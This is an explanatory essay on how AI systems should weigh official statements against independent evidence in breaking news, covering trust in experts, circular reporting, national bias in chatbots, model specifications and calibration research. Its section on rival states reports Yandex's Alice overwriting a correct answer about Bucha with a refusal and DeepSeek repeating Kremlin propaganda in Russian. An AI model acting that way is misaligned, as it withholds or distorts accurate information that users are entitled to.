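Much of the dispute depends on whether officials or independent investigators are right more often. If officials were more accurate, even about accusations against themselves, deference would be the better policy for most users. The Washington Post's list of drivers shot by immigration officers suggests they aren't, since six of the 16 official accounts it describes are now in serious doubt. But nobody has checked how accurate independent analyses of the same 16 shootings were, so the comparison is incomplete.

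### Choosing between experts

Philosophers have studied the similar problem of how a novice should decide which expert to believe. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, the experts' credentials and others' appraisals of them, the interests that might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

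Hours after an explosion, much of the evidence about whether to trust an authority is missing. The parties have barely answered one another, and few other experts have examined the event. No credential makes someone an expert on who bombed a particular port, though some people are experts on parts of the question, such as missile debris or the sound of gunfire. An authority's interests and track record are available immediately because they existed before the event, so they should count for a lot at first and for less as physical evidence arrives.

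Goldman notes that a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse occurs. Similarly, an AI system that can't yet check a ministry's claim about tonight's events may be able to check what the ministry said about last year's strikes.

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that if I conscientiously judge that someone is more likely than I am to reach the truth, that person's belief should replace my own reasons on the question rather than be added to them. Part of her argument is about accuracy, since a patient who overrules a better-informed doctor whenever the doctor seems wrong will usually do worse than one who always defers.

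Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. An authority gets such questions right 90% of the time and an AI system 70%, and their errors are independent. The system should then side with the authority whenever they disagree, as Zagzebski's argument implies. But its own reading still affects how confident it should be:

**when they agree: 9 × 7/3 = 21 to 1, or 95%**

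**when they disagree: 9 ÷ 7/3 ≈ 3.9 to 1, or 79%**

A system that replaced its own reasons with the authority's belief would report 90% in both cases. It would be too cautious when its own reasons supported that belief and too confident when they didn't.

The system's 70% is also an average over easy and hard cases, so the system should not defer in every case. If debris and satellite images favor the opposite answer by 20 to 1, they outweigh the authority's 9 to 1, and the system should side with the evidence.

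Jennifer Lackey makes a different objection in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021). If an authority's word replaces all of a follower's other reasons, the follower has no way left to recognize abuse. If a trusted religious leader declared that a harmful act was right, the follower would have no grounds to resist. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence that other evidence can outweigh.

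A defender of Zagzebski can answer that someone who defers to an authority sets aside only their reasons about the question itself and keeps any reasons to doubt the authority. These are hard to separate while the facts of an event are still being established. The satellite images of Minab were evidence about both who hit the school and whether to believe Trump's account. A system that ignored the images when judging who hit the school could hardly use them to judge his account.

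Zagzebski's conditions are also demanding, and a press secretary speaking twenty minutes after an explosion doesn't meet them. A medical examiner who has done an autopsy might meet them for the cause of death, but not for whether the killing was a crime.

### Official stories and conspiracy theories

Philosophers who write about conspiracy theories disagree about whether being official makes an account more credible. In *Radically Socialized Knowledge and Conspiracy Theories* (2007), Neil Levy argues that a conspiracy theory is unwarranted, at least at first sight, if it conflicts with the account of the relevant epistemic authorities. He means properly constituted networks of inquirers who examine and criticize one another's work, and a government doesn't automatically count as one.

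On the first day of a developing event, such a network has usually not reached a conclusion, so an AI system following Levy's argument has little to defer to. The argument becomes more useful as inquiries finish. By November 2026, open-source investigators, major newsrooms and a UN mission agreed that the United States had hit the school in Minab. On Levy's view, their conclusion deserved more deference than the president's denial.

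David Coady is more suspicious of official accounts. In *What to Believe Now* (2012), he compares the term "conspiracy theory" to "heresy", because both can stigmatize people for disagreeing with an approved belief. Many claims called conspiracy theories are false, but the label is not a reason to reject them, so an AI system should explain what evidence counts against them.

Brian Keeley, in *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), accepts that some conspiracies are real, as Watergate was, and finds no simple test that rules out the false ones in advance. But he points out that as investigations accumulate, a believer has to suppose that more and more people are lying or mistaken, until there is hardly anyone left to trust. He also warns against relying on stray facts that the accepted account doesn't explain. Even a true account will leave some facts unexplained, because some of the reported facts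 are wrong.

Keeley's argument is the most useful of the three for an event that has just happened because it applies to governments as well as to their critics. Conflicting details are normal in the first hours, so a single odd detail shouldn't count for much against anyone's account. On the night of the al-Ahli explosion, either main theory required only a few people to be wrong. In November, someone who denied American responsibility for Minab would have to believe that the satellite analysts, the weapons specialists, the UN mission and the Pentagon's own investigators were all mistaken.

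### Ten outlets and one press statement

Goldman also explains why the number of people who agree can mislead. If a follower would repeat whatever a guru says, true or false, the follower's agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's word. Similarly, news outlets that reprint a press statement add no evidence for it.

Suppose a ministry announces that country A fired the missile at the port, and ten outlets report it. In the table, the odds start even and each independent source has a likelihood ratio of 3. The numbers are invented.

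| How the outlets got the claim | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten repeated the ministry's statement | 3 | 75% |
| Nine repeated it and one found its own source | 3 × 3 = 9 | 90% |
| Each had an independent source | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 | 99.998% |

The same ten headlines can therefore justify very different degrees of confidence. Suppose, as an intermediate case, that all ten outlets called the same hospital before publishing, and the call made them 1.5 times as likely to publish if the claim was true. That counts as one check, not ten, so the ratio rises from 3 to 4.5 and the probability to 82%.

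An AI system can often detect copying. Shared quotations, identical casualty figures and links to the same news agency suggest a common origin. Different wording doesn't prove independence, since journalists routinely rewrite agency copy. The system should trace each report to the witness or record it relies on, then count those original sources.

### A chatbot's error in an intelligence report

Circular reporting occurs when a claim travels through several channels and returns looking like confirmation. AI systems can now start this process. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

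An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for intelligence reports, which apparently made it look like ordinary analysis. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that commanders treated the finding as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship. They called off the operation when officials examined the underlying intelligence.

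The coverage is an example of many reports with one origin. Schuler, The Maritime Executive and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) all rely on CNN. CNN had four anonymous sources, but fewer for some details. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) attributes the preparations for boarding to two of them, and the claim that planes were in the air to one of those two and one other source. A single source called the report "entirely false", and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

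If CNN's account is right, the case weakens the argument from access. The analyst had classified material that no outsider could see, but the false conclusion came from the chatbot. If the boarding had gone ahead, a spokesperson might have announced that intelligence showed nuclear components on board. Dozens of outlets would have quoted the announcement, and another chatbot would have found the US government and the world's press in agreement, even though the announcement and the coverage both came from one AI system's wrong answer.

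Officials caught the error because they checked the evidence behind the report. An AI system that reads "intelligence indicates" usually can't do that. When a system helps write such a report, it should distinguish what a document lists from what the system has inferred, and preserve that distinction when asked to reformat the text. The Maritime Executive also reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them.

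### Rival states and their AI systems

A rule to defer to officials also has to specify which ones. On March 7, a chatbot that deferred to U.S. officials would have blamed Iran for the Minab strike, and one that deferred to Iranian officials would have blamed the United States.

In *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, Asmolov (2026) describes a growing demand for "epistemic sovereignty", a state's authority to decide what counts as knowledge within its political community. Russia already sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, and the head of the state news agency TASS says the network uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats this claim as a statement of intent rather than proof that the system works.

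Fact-checking by a state can use a true observation to support a false conclusion. Asmolov describes fact-checkers associated with the Iranian government who pointed to AI-modified images of protests and presented them as evidence that the protests were staged. An AI system that accepted the correct finding about the images might also accept the false conclusion about the protests.

A small study suggests that answers already depend on which chatbot is asked and in which language. In *Russia's war in Ukraine*, Nilsson-Julien describes research published in January 2026 by the Policy Genome project, which put seven questions about Russian propaganda narratives to six chatbots. Alice, made by the Russian company Yandex, refused to answer in English, mostly refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers in Ukrainian, and mostly repeated disinformation in Russian. When asked in English whether the massacre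 of civilians in Bucha was staged, Alice first gave a correct answer, then overwrote it with a refusal. This suggests that the system had the correct information and a later step blocked it.

DeepSeek, a Chinese model, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of its Russian-language answers and gave misleading facts in another 14%. It was mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian. The test had seven questions, so the Russian percentages probably represent two answers and one answer, respectively. That is enough to show that the problem occurs, but too few answers to measure how common it is.

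The Western models were mostly reliable, and ChatGPT was the most accurate, but the researchers found some "false balance". When asked who provoked the conflict, Grok replied that the answer "depends on one's perspective". The criticism is only partly fair, because people can reasonably disagree about what led to a war, and Grok also said that discussion should rest on verifiable facts. But a good answer would state as fact that Russia decided to launch a full-scale invasion in February 2022 before discussing the causes.

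Asmolov proposes that AI systems should spend less effort ruling claims true or false and more effort showing how different sides understand an event. He calls this ambivalence, not relativism, because he doesn't think all claims are equally valid. A system would separate verifiable claims from contested interpretations and underlying assumptions. He describes the idea as exploratory and largely untested.

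The separation is useful, but a system should treat who fired a missile as a verifiable question even when a government disputes the answer. Asmolov hopes that presenting several perspectives will make AI harder for authoritarian states to exploit. It could make AI easier to exploit when a state's aim is only to create doubt.

A developer could test for national bias by swapping the countries in a question while keeping the evidence the same. If a system's answer is "probably" when satellite images and debris implicate Iran, it should also be "probably" when equally good evidence implicates the United States. Differences in track record can justify somewhat different answers, but the system should be able to state what those differences are.

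### What the written rules require

AI companies and the US government have published rules on how models should handle facts, but none of the rules discussed here covers how a model should weigh an official denial against footage.

Anthropic's constitution says that truth-seeking can require disagreeing with experts. It also asks Claude to be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning". Claude should be even-handed on contested questions, but "none of this licenses false balance, or cowardice about uncomfortable truths". Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally "say so plainly, even when that is unwelcome to some".

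These provisions favor evidence over rank, but the constitution's example of clear evidence is the roundness of the Earth. A dispute about a strike that happened this morning is about facts rather than values, but the evidence is less clear. Claude is also supposed to be skeptical of unreliable websites, which helps it judge a fake blog but not a defense ministry's official page.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks models to describe the significant views on a disputed topic and explain how much support each has. It also lists being "misled by a third party" among the ways a model can go wrong, and gives malicious instructions on a website as the example. A false press statement misleads a model differently, by giving it false information instead of an instruction.

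OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that "can only be overridden by explicit instructions". In its own products, such as ChatGPT, the company promises never to use system messages (hidden instructions that set a model's behavior) to intentionally compromise objectivity. The promise doesn't cover products that other developers build on its models, so a ministry could presumably build a chatbot and explicitly instruct it to follow the ministry's account. OpenAI says explicit instructions keep departures from the defaults transparent, but users may never see the developer's instructions.

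xAI has published the instructions it gives Grok. In May 2025 they included "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and in July 2025 "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The first is reasonable if "blindly" carries its full meaning. But suspicion of established outlets can push a model toward anonymous posts, which are often worse, and Grok's answers about Minab seem to have suffered from exactly that. It is also hard to know which version of such rules applies on a given day. xAI can change its instructions overnight, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* told readers that the company would no longer announce every update in a blog post.

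A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models that federal agencies buy to prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 telling agencies to write these principles into contracts and obtain documentation from vendors.

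The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty suits developing events well. But the order doesn't specify whether a government's own statement counts as "reliable information" when that government is accused of something. In such a case, the government is both the buyer and a party to the dispute. Under the order, an agency can end a contract for noncompliance and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. A vendor might hesitate to let its model contradict a president, even though the order's text supports answers that follow the evidence. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, which may well include the kind of chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo.

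A developer could fill the common gap with a rule like this:

When a government or other body is a party to an event, an AI should report that body's account and say who gave it. The AI should consider whether that person was in a position to know and whether they had a reason to mislead. It should count repeated reports of one statement as one source. It should give more weight to evidence that others can examine than to the speaker's rank, and apply the same standard to every country.

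## How can confidence be calibrated before the answer is known?

An AI system can weigh the evidence about an event sensibly and still be too sure of its conclusion. Its confidence is calibrated if 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true, and the same holds at every other level:

**P(claim is true | stated probability is p) = p, for every p**

Calibration can be judged only from a system's record on many claims. If a system gives an 80% chance that country A fired a missile and it turns out that country B did, that one error doesn't show whether the system was overconfident or just unlucky.

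The Brier score is a common measure of such a record. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

**Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²**

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. A system whose best estimate is 80% can expect a score of 0.16 if it reports 80%, but 0.20 if it reports 100%.

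### Ten claims about one attack

Suppose a system gave these probabilities at midday for ten claims about the missile attack on the port city, and investigators later settled all ten.

| Claim | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missile hit before 8:15 am | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| It hit the customs house | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Country A fired it | 80% | True | 0.04 |
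| The most-viewed clip is from this morning | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| At least ten people died | 80% | False | 0.64 |
| A second missile hit the port | 20% | True | 0.64 |
| Soldiers were in the building | 20% | False | 0.04 |
| Country A gave a warning | 20% | False | 0.04 |
| The fire reached a fuel depot | 20% | False | 0.04 |
| A ship sank | 20% | False | 0.04 |

The squared errors for the ten claims add up to 1.60, so the Brier score is 0.16. The system is also perfectly calibrated on these claims, because four of the five it rated 80% likely were true, as was one of the five it rated 20% likely.

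A system that answered "50%" every time would also be perfectly calibrated, since half of the claims were true. But its answers would be useless because they would be the same for the customs house and the sunken ship. The system would lack discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim got a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one (a tie counts as half).

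| Answers to the ten claims | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20%, as above | Yes | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 50% every time | Yes | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99% instead of 80%, 1% instead of 20% | No | 0.80 | 0.196 |

The Brier score depends on both qualities. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use a standard formula that splits it into three parts:

**Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty**

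The uncertainty term, here 0.25, is the score for always giving the overall share of true claims as the probability. For the midday answers, the formula gives 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

A Brier score, where lower is better, means little without a baseline. Li, Li and Cong gave six models questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search or other context. On the more recent questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, but always giving the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216, which is much closer to the models' scores.

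ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options. Guessing at random and reporting 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing. The paper concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That is weakly supported, because its Brier score equals the best one to three decimal places, and the Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone.

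### While the evidence is still changing

The right probability for a claim about a developing event can change every hour. In the port city, 33% was reasonable at ten in the morning and 80% at midday. The answer may take months, as it did for the school in Minab, or never come, which is still possible for the al-Ahli hospital. The body that gives the answer may also be the one accused.

Some miscalibration can be detected before any answers are known. If a system is calibrated at both noon and midnight, its average probability across a large set of claims should match the share of those claims that are true each time, so the average should hardly change. If the average over 500 claims about many events rises from 60% at noon to 75% at midnight, the system was almost certainly miscalibrated at one of those times at least, though the rise doesn't show which. Individual probabilities can still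 move a long way, as they should have for Minab, but the rises and falls should roughly cancel out.

Testers who check a system's confidence against later evidence have to choose the claims before that evidence appears, or they may pick the ones that came true. A system that always answers "50%" can pass if about half the claims turn out to be true, so the test can reveal bad calibration, but passing it doesn't mean a system is useful.

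### Who decides what was true

To compute a Brier score, someone has to decide which claims were true. One option is to set a date, such as 30 days after the event, and score only the claims that investigators have settled by then. This favors claims that are quick to settle, such as where a missile landed. A claim's wording also affects whether it counts as true. In November 2026, "the United States hit the school in Minab" was true, but "the Pentagon has accepted responsibility" was false.

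Prediction markets have had trouble with both the wording of contracts and the sources used to settle them. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" peace that the contract required. Gizmodo reports that another market, on whether Iran would strike Israel on March 10, had nearly $16 million at stake and did not count intercepted missiles. Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent, had reported a missile impact in central Israel. His article *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* describes death threats from bettors who wanted him to change the report. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he left the report unchanged and went to the police. A test that relied on one reporter or ministry would have the same weakness, though with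 less money at stake.

A panel of investigators can judge claims that no official will settle. But its members may all misread the same footage, or be influenced by how the story turned out. Testers should hide the AI systems' answers from the panel and let it give probabilities instead of verdicts. If the panel puts the chance that a Palestinian rocket hit al-Ahli at 80%, a system that said 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, and one that said 97% has 0.19 (lower is better).

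Scoring against the later consensus is easier, but it rewards systems for agreeing with whatever most outlets repeated. A crowd of forecasters can provide a standard on the same day. *ForecastBench* (2024) scores forecasts on unsettled market questions by their squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day, then rescores them against the outcome once it is known. Until then, a system that copied the crowd would score almost perfectly, even if the crowd was wrong.

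Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, argue that comparing forecasts with the final outcome penalizes justified uncertainty. That is true of any single claim, but over hundreds of claims the Brier score still favors the system with the best-justified probabilities. Crowd forecasts are therefore mainly useful as a benchmark when there are few outcomes or none yet.

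If the accused body settles the claims, a well-calibrated system can look overconfident. Suppose an army confirms 60% of true accusations and 2% of false ones, and a system gives 100 accusations a probability of 70%. If the system is calibrated, 70 are true, and the army confirms about 43 of the 100:

**70 × 0.60 + 30 × 0.02 = 42.6**

A tester who treated the army's answers as the truth would conclude that the system's confidence should have been 43%. Training on those answers would lower its confidence in accusations against armies that rarely admit anything. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes surrogate scoring, which uses known error rates to correct each score so that, on average, it equals the Brier score against the truth. Here, that correction would require knowing how often an army denies true accusations, which nobody knows for most armies.

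Other methods estimate the error rates from the forecasters' own predictions, as *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains. These methods could go badly wrong when many people make the same mistake, as happened on the night of the al-Ahli explosion.

### Confidence that follows the evidence

In most calibration research, a model answers each question with a fixed set of evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, varied the evidence for the same question. They used real hospital admissions, medical exam questions, and questions that require combining several Wikipedia paragraphs. For each question they built several "evidence states", such as a patient's history alone or the history plus a scan. A model answered ten times from each state, and they used the share of correct answers as the target for its confidence in that state.

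The researchers then trained the model to predict this share before answering. They gave it a choice between answering now and seeking more information, and used the probability it assigned to "answer" as its confidence, rather than asking it to write a number.

Across four models, ranging from 4 billion parameters to Kimi K2.6, training lowered the Brier score by 20–60% and raised AUROC by up to 0.16. Some questions required three paragraphs, two of which were useless without the last. Given only those two, a model answered correctly 6% of the time, but its confidence was 71% before training and 16% afterward. The untrained model had become more confident with every relevant paragraph. A chatbot might similarly become more confident about which weapon caused an explosion after reading ten articles that don't identify it.

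The study didn't include news, and its extra paragraphs were irrelevant rather than false. A developing event also produces forged videos and mistaken reports, so more evidence can make a correct answer less likely. The method also needs known answers for training, so a version for news would have to be trained on replays of settled events, using only the pages that were public at each hour.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos tested how models update their forecasts in response to real news. They took 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item from the forecasting site Metaculus and compared each model's change in probability with the crowd's. The best of six small models matched the direction of the crowd's change (up, down or no change) only 35% of the time, about what random guessing among three options would give. The researchers describe the models' changes as much too small.

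The scale may explain part of this tendency to stay put. The models answered from 1 to 10, so they couldn't report a small change, while the researchers counted even tiny movements by the crowd. But the tendency also appeared when the researchers asked directly whether the news should move the forecast. The two larger models favored the answer "still", though the better of them now matched the crowd 49% of the time. Giving them all the news so far instead of the latest item made both worse, often because they predicted a rise when the crowd hadn't moved.

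None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and current models are far stronger. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested 15 setups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on short descriptions of everyday scenes. Given new information, all of them moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. Thirteen moved 2 to 9 points less when the information began with "Someone said that" than when it was stated as something learned.

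Discounting hearsay is sensible, but nobody knows how large the discount should have been, because the data shows only which direction the models should have moved. In some setups, the hearsay wording also made models move in the wrong direction more often, which is harder to defend.

A system could also update its confidence explicitly, one piece of evidence at a time. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does this with Bayes' rule, using a model to rate how typical each new piece looks if the claim is true and if it is false. Each rating is conditioned on earlier evidence to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

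### Confidence in answers and in footage

Models can be good at judging their own answers to settled questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer 99 trivia questions and state their confidence in each answer. The Brier scores were 0.042 and 0.049, and AUROC was 0.96 and 0.94. But rewording the request for confidence moved the reported confidence across an 80% threshold for 4–9% of the answers, even though the answers hadn't changed.

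Asking a model the same question again was a poor check on its answer. DeepSeek repeated the same wrong answer in all three extra attempts for four of its nine errors, and Sonnet did so for two of its eight.

The answer key also contained mistakes, and correcting them raised the models' measured accuracy by three to four points. When a key wrongly marks a confident answer as false, the model looks overconfident. The same happens when a model is scored against an army's mistaken ruling on accusations against itself. The study excludes claims whose truth changes over time, such as a rising death toll, so we can't tell from its good scores how these models would do on the first day of an event.

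In *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge how probable a claim is, given a video and its sound. On clips with both, its root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, was about 28 percentage points, compared with 39 for a larger model without the training.

Models were scored against the judgments of four annotators on ten topics, not against what had actually happened. Many people misread the light in the al-Ahli livestream, and a model that misread it the same way would have scored well.

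### Training a model to state its confidence

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to report the chance that its answer was wrong:

1. The model answers each training question several times, and software measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Widely varying answers suggest that the model is unsure.
2. The researchers use questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts this variation into a probability of error. If answers with a certain amount of variation are wrong 30% of the time, the target becomes 30%.
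3. The model sees a question and one of its own answers, reasons about how sure it should be, and gives a number. Its reward is higher the closer this number is to the target.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of reasoning that earned high rewards more likely, and the researchers test the model on new questions.

Before training, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy averaged 42 percentage points. Training with the first reward reduced it to 7 points, and training with a reward based on the Brier score reduced it to 16. On school math problems, which were not in the training data, the gap was 3 points with the first reward and 33 with the Brier-based one. The model was about equally good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones under both rewards, so the first reward's advantage was almost entirely in calibration.

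Measuring how much a model's answers vary is the weak step for breaking news. If a search returns one false headline, the model may repeat it in every answer, and that consistency would look like a reason for confidence. Calibrating confidence against what actually happened would avoid this, but only for events whose facts have been reliably established.

### Three doubts behind one number

An answer of 79% can combine doubts about whether the search found the right pages, whether those pages are accurate, and whether accurate pages would settle the question. *When to Trust* (2026) partly separates these doubts for systems that answer from a database of linked facts, by measuring uncertainty about the retrieved facts and uncertainty about the reasoning separately.

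The table uses invented numbers to show three ways to reach 79% confidence that country A fired the missile. It assumes that if anything goes wrong, the system returns to its starting estimate of one in three.

| Main doubt | Right pages found | Pages accurate | Evidence settles it | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 72% | 98% | 97% | Searching in the local language |
| Accuracy | 98% | 72% | 97% | Checking the clip's provenance |
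| Inference | 97% | 98% | 72% | Waiting for debris or a second angle |

In each row, the three figures multiply to about 68%. If something has gone wrong (32%), there is still a one-in-three chance that A is responsible, which adds 11 points and brings the total to 79%. A user who hears only "79%" can't tell whether another search would help or whether everyone has to wait.

Separating the doubts also makes calibration easier to test early. Within a day or so, a skilled researcher can often tell whether a system missed an important page or whether a clip is older than the event. A developer could use those findings to calibrate the system's confidence about pages and clips long before anyone establishes who fired the missile, though this wouldn't show whether the system draws the right conclusions from that evidence.

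### A test set for developing events

No published test set seems to measure calibration on developing events properly. *SemEval-2017 Task 8* (Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2017) describes what may be the closest, an older contest called RumourEval. Its training data had 297 Twitter threads about rumors from eight events, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting. The organizers barred systems from using outside information published after a rumor was resolved. Journalists decided which rumors were true, partly from official statements, and left 98 of the 297 unverified.

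The RumourEval contest scored confidence badly because it penalized a wrong answer equally whether the system was 51% or 100% sure. On rumors that journalists had settled, a system therefore gained nothing by admitting doubt. None of the five teams that judged whether rumors were true beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer. The organizers ended the contest after 2019, according to *Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models* (2024).

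A better test would begin when the event does. Testers would select events by a fixed rule, such as including every strike that two news agencies report, so that they don't collect only famous failures. They would write separate claims about the place, weapon, attacker, death toll and intent before anyone knew the answers. They would also save public pages, posts and videos after one hour, six hours, a day, a week and a month, including material in local languages and material that people later delete.

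Each AI system would then give a probability for every claim at each of these times, using only the material saved by then. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) similarly asked each of 322 market questions at five dates. A panel that hadn't seen the systems' answers would judge the claims after a month and again after a year. It would record which judgments relied on an interested party and give probabilities for any claims that were still open. The events would have to be newer than the models' training data, so testers would need to keep adding new ones.

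The test would also need many events, not just many claims. With 100 independent claims at 80%, a perfectly calibrated system would usually see between 72 and 88 turn out to be true. But if a system is wrong about the missile, it may also be wrong about the attacker and the motive. If the ten claims about each event were always all true or all false, 100 claims from ten events would provide only as much evidence as ten independent claims, and the share that turned out to be true could easily be as low as 60%.

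## How should an AI put its uncertainty into words?

An AI system can have well-calibrated probabilities and still mislead people with its wording. If a chatbot writes that country A "likely" fired a missile, one reader may take that to mean a 55% chance and another a 95% chance. An AI system is clearest when it puts a rough number next to the word, explains what the estimate is based on, and hedges only the parts that are in doubt.

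### What readers take "likely" to mean

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped approve the wording, what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent put the odds at 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

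Kent proposed assigning fixed odds to a few phrases. US intelligence analysts must now use a similar scale from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published in 2015.

| ICD 203 phrase | Probability | Kent's nearest phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
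| Very unlikely | 5–20% | none | |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | none | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

Established facts don't need these phrases. In Kent's example, an analyst with a clear aerial photograph states as fact that there is an airfield, but says it is "almost certainly" a military one.

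A chatbot should write "probably (about 80%)" in the sentence itself rather than rely on a glossary, because a scale doesn't help readers who never look at it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probabilities the wording meant. Their answers matched the ICD 203 ranges by 32% on average when they saw only the words, and by 66% when the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Putting the numbers behind a link or in a pop-up did not help substantially. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes a test with 1,202 people in which numerical ranges without any words also conveyed the intended meaning better than words did.

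Experts disagree about these words too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. Official scales also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% on NATO's scale and 66–100% on the UN climate panel's. A 57% chance is "likely" under ICD 203 but not on either of those scales.

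### Likely, but on thin evidence

ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. "Likely" describes the chance that a claim is true, while "low confidence" describes the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. The National Intelligence University explains in a 2019 paper, which ODNI released in 2024, that sentences containing both had confused senior officials.

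In the port city example, suppose country A fired seven of the last ten missiles that hit the port. Before anyone has published a clip or found debris, an AI could reasonably say that A probably fired this one too, with about a 70% chance. But that estimate is based only on past attacks. A month later, investigators who have studied the debris and radar data might also arrive at 70%, because some of their evidence suggests that A didn't fire it.

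The early estimate of 70% could change a lot by evening. A photograph of the debris with a likelihood ratio of 20 for or against A would move it to 98% or 10%. After a month of investigation, new evidence usually moves an estimate less. A likelihood ratio of 2 in either direction would move the same 70% only to 82% or 54%.

According to NIU's paper, the distinction is still unclear in practice, partly because the same factors affect both judgments, and most reports seem to default to "moderate" confidence. A chatbot can avoid the problem by describing the evidence instead of grading it: "Country A probably fired it, but I'm going only by earlier attacks. Nobody has published evidence from this morning."

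### How well models choose their words

Models understand probability words roughly as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to eleven expressions, and the models ranked them in the same order as people. They differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, also found that models often attach less uncertainty to "possible" than people do. A chatbot that reads "possible" in an official statement might therefore overstate the claim in its summary. Kent wanted to reserve the word for things whose odds nobody could estimate, which is a sensible rule for a chatbot too.

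Choosing words is harder. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) tested nine models on sets of 100 predicted probabilities of an event, such as a flood. For each set, the model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. Most models answered fairly consistently, but their phrases matched the numbers poorly. GPT-5.4 was the exception on likelihood, scoring 0.96 out of 1, but it scored only 0.37 on uncertainty. All nine models kept to moderate phrases for uncertainty, such as "somewhat certain".

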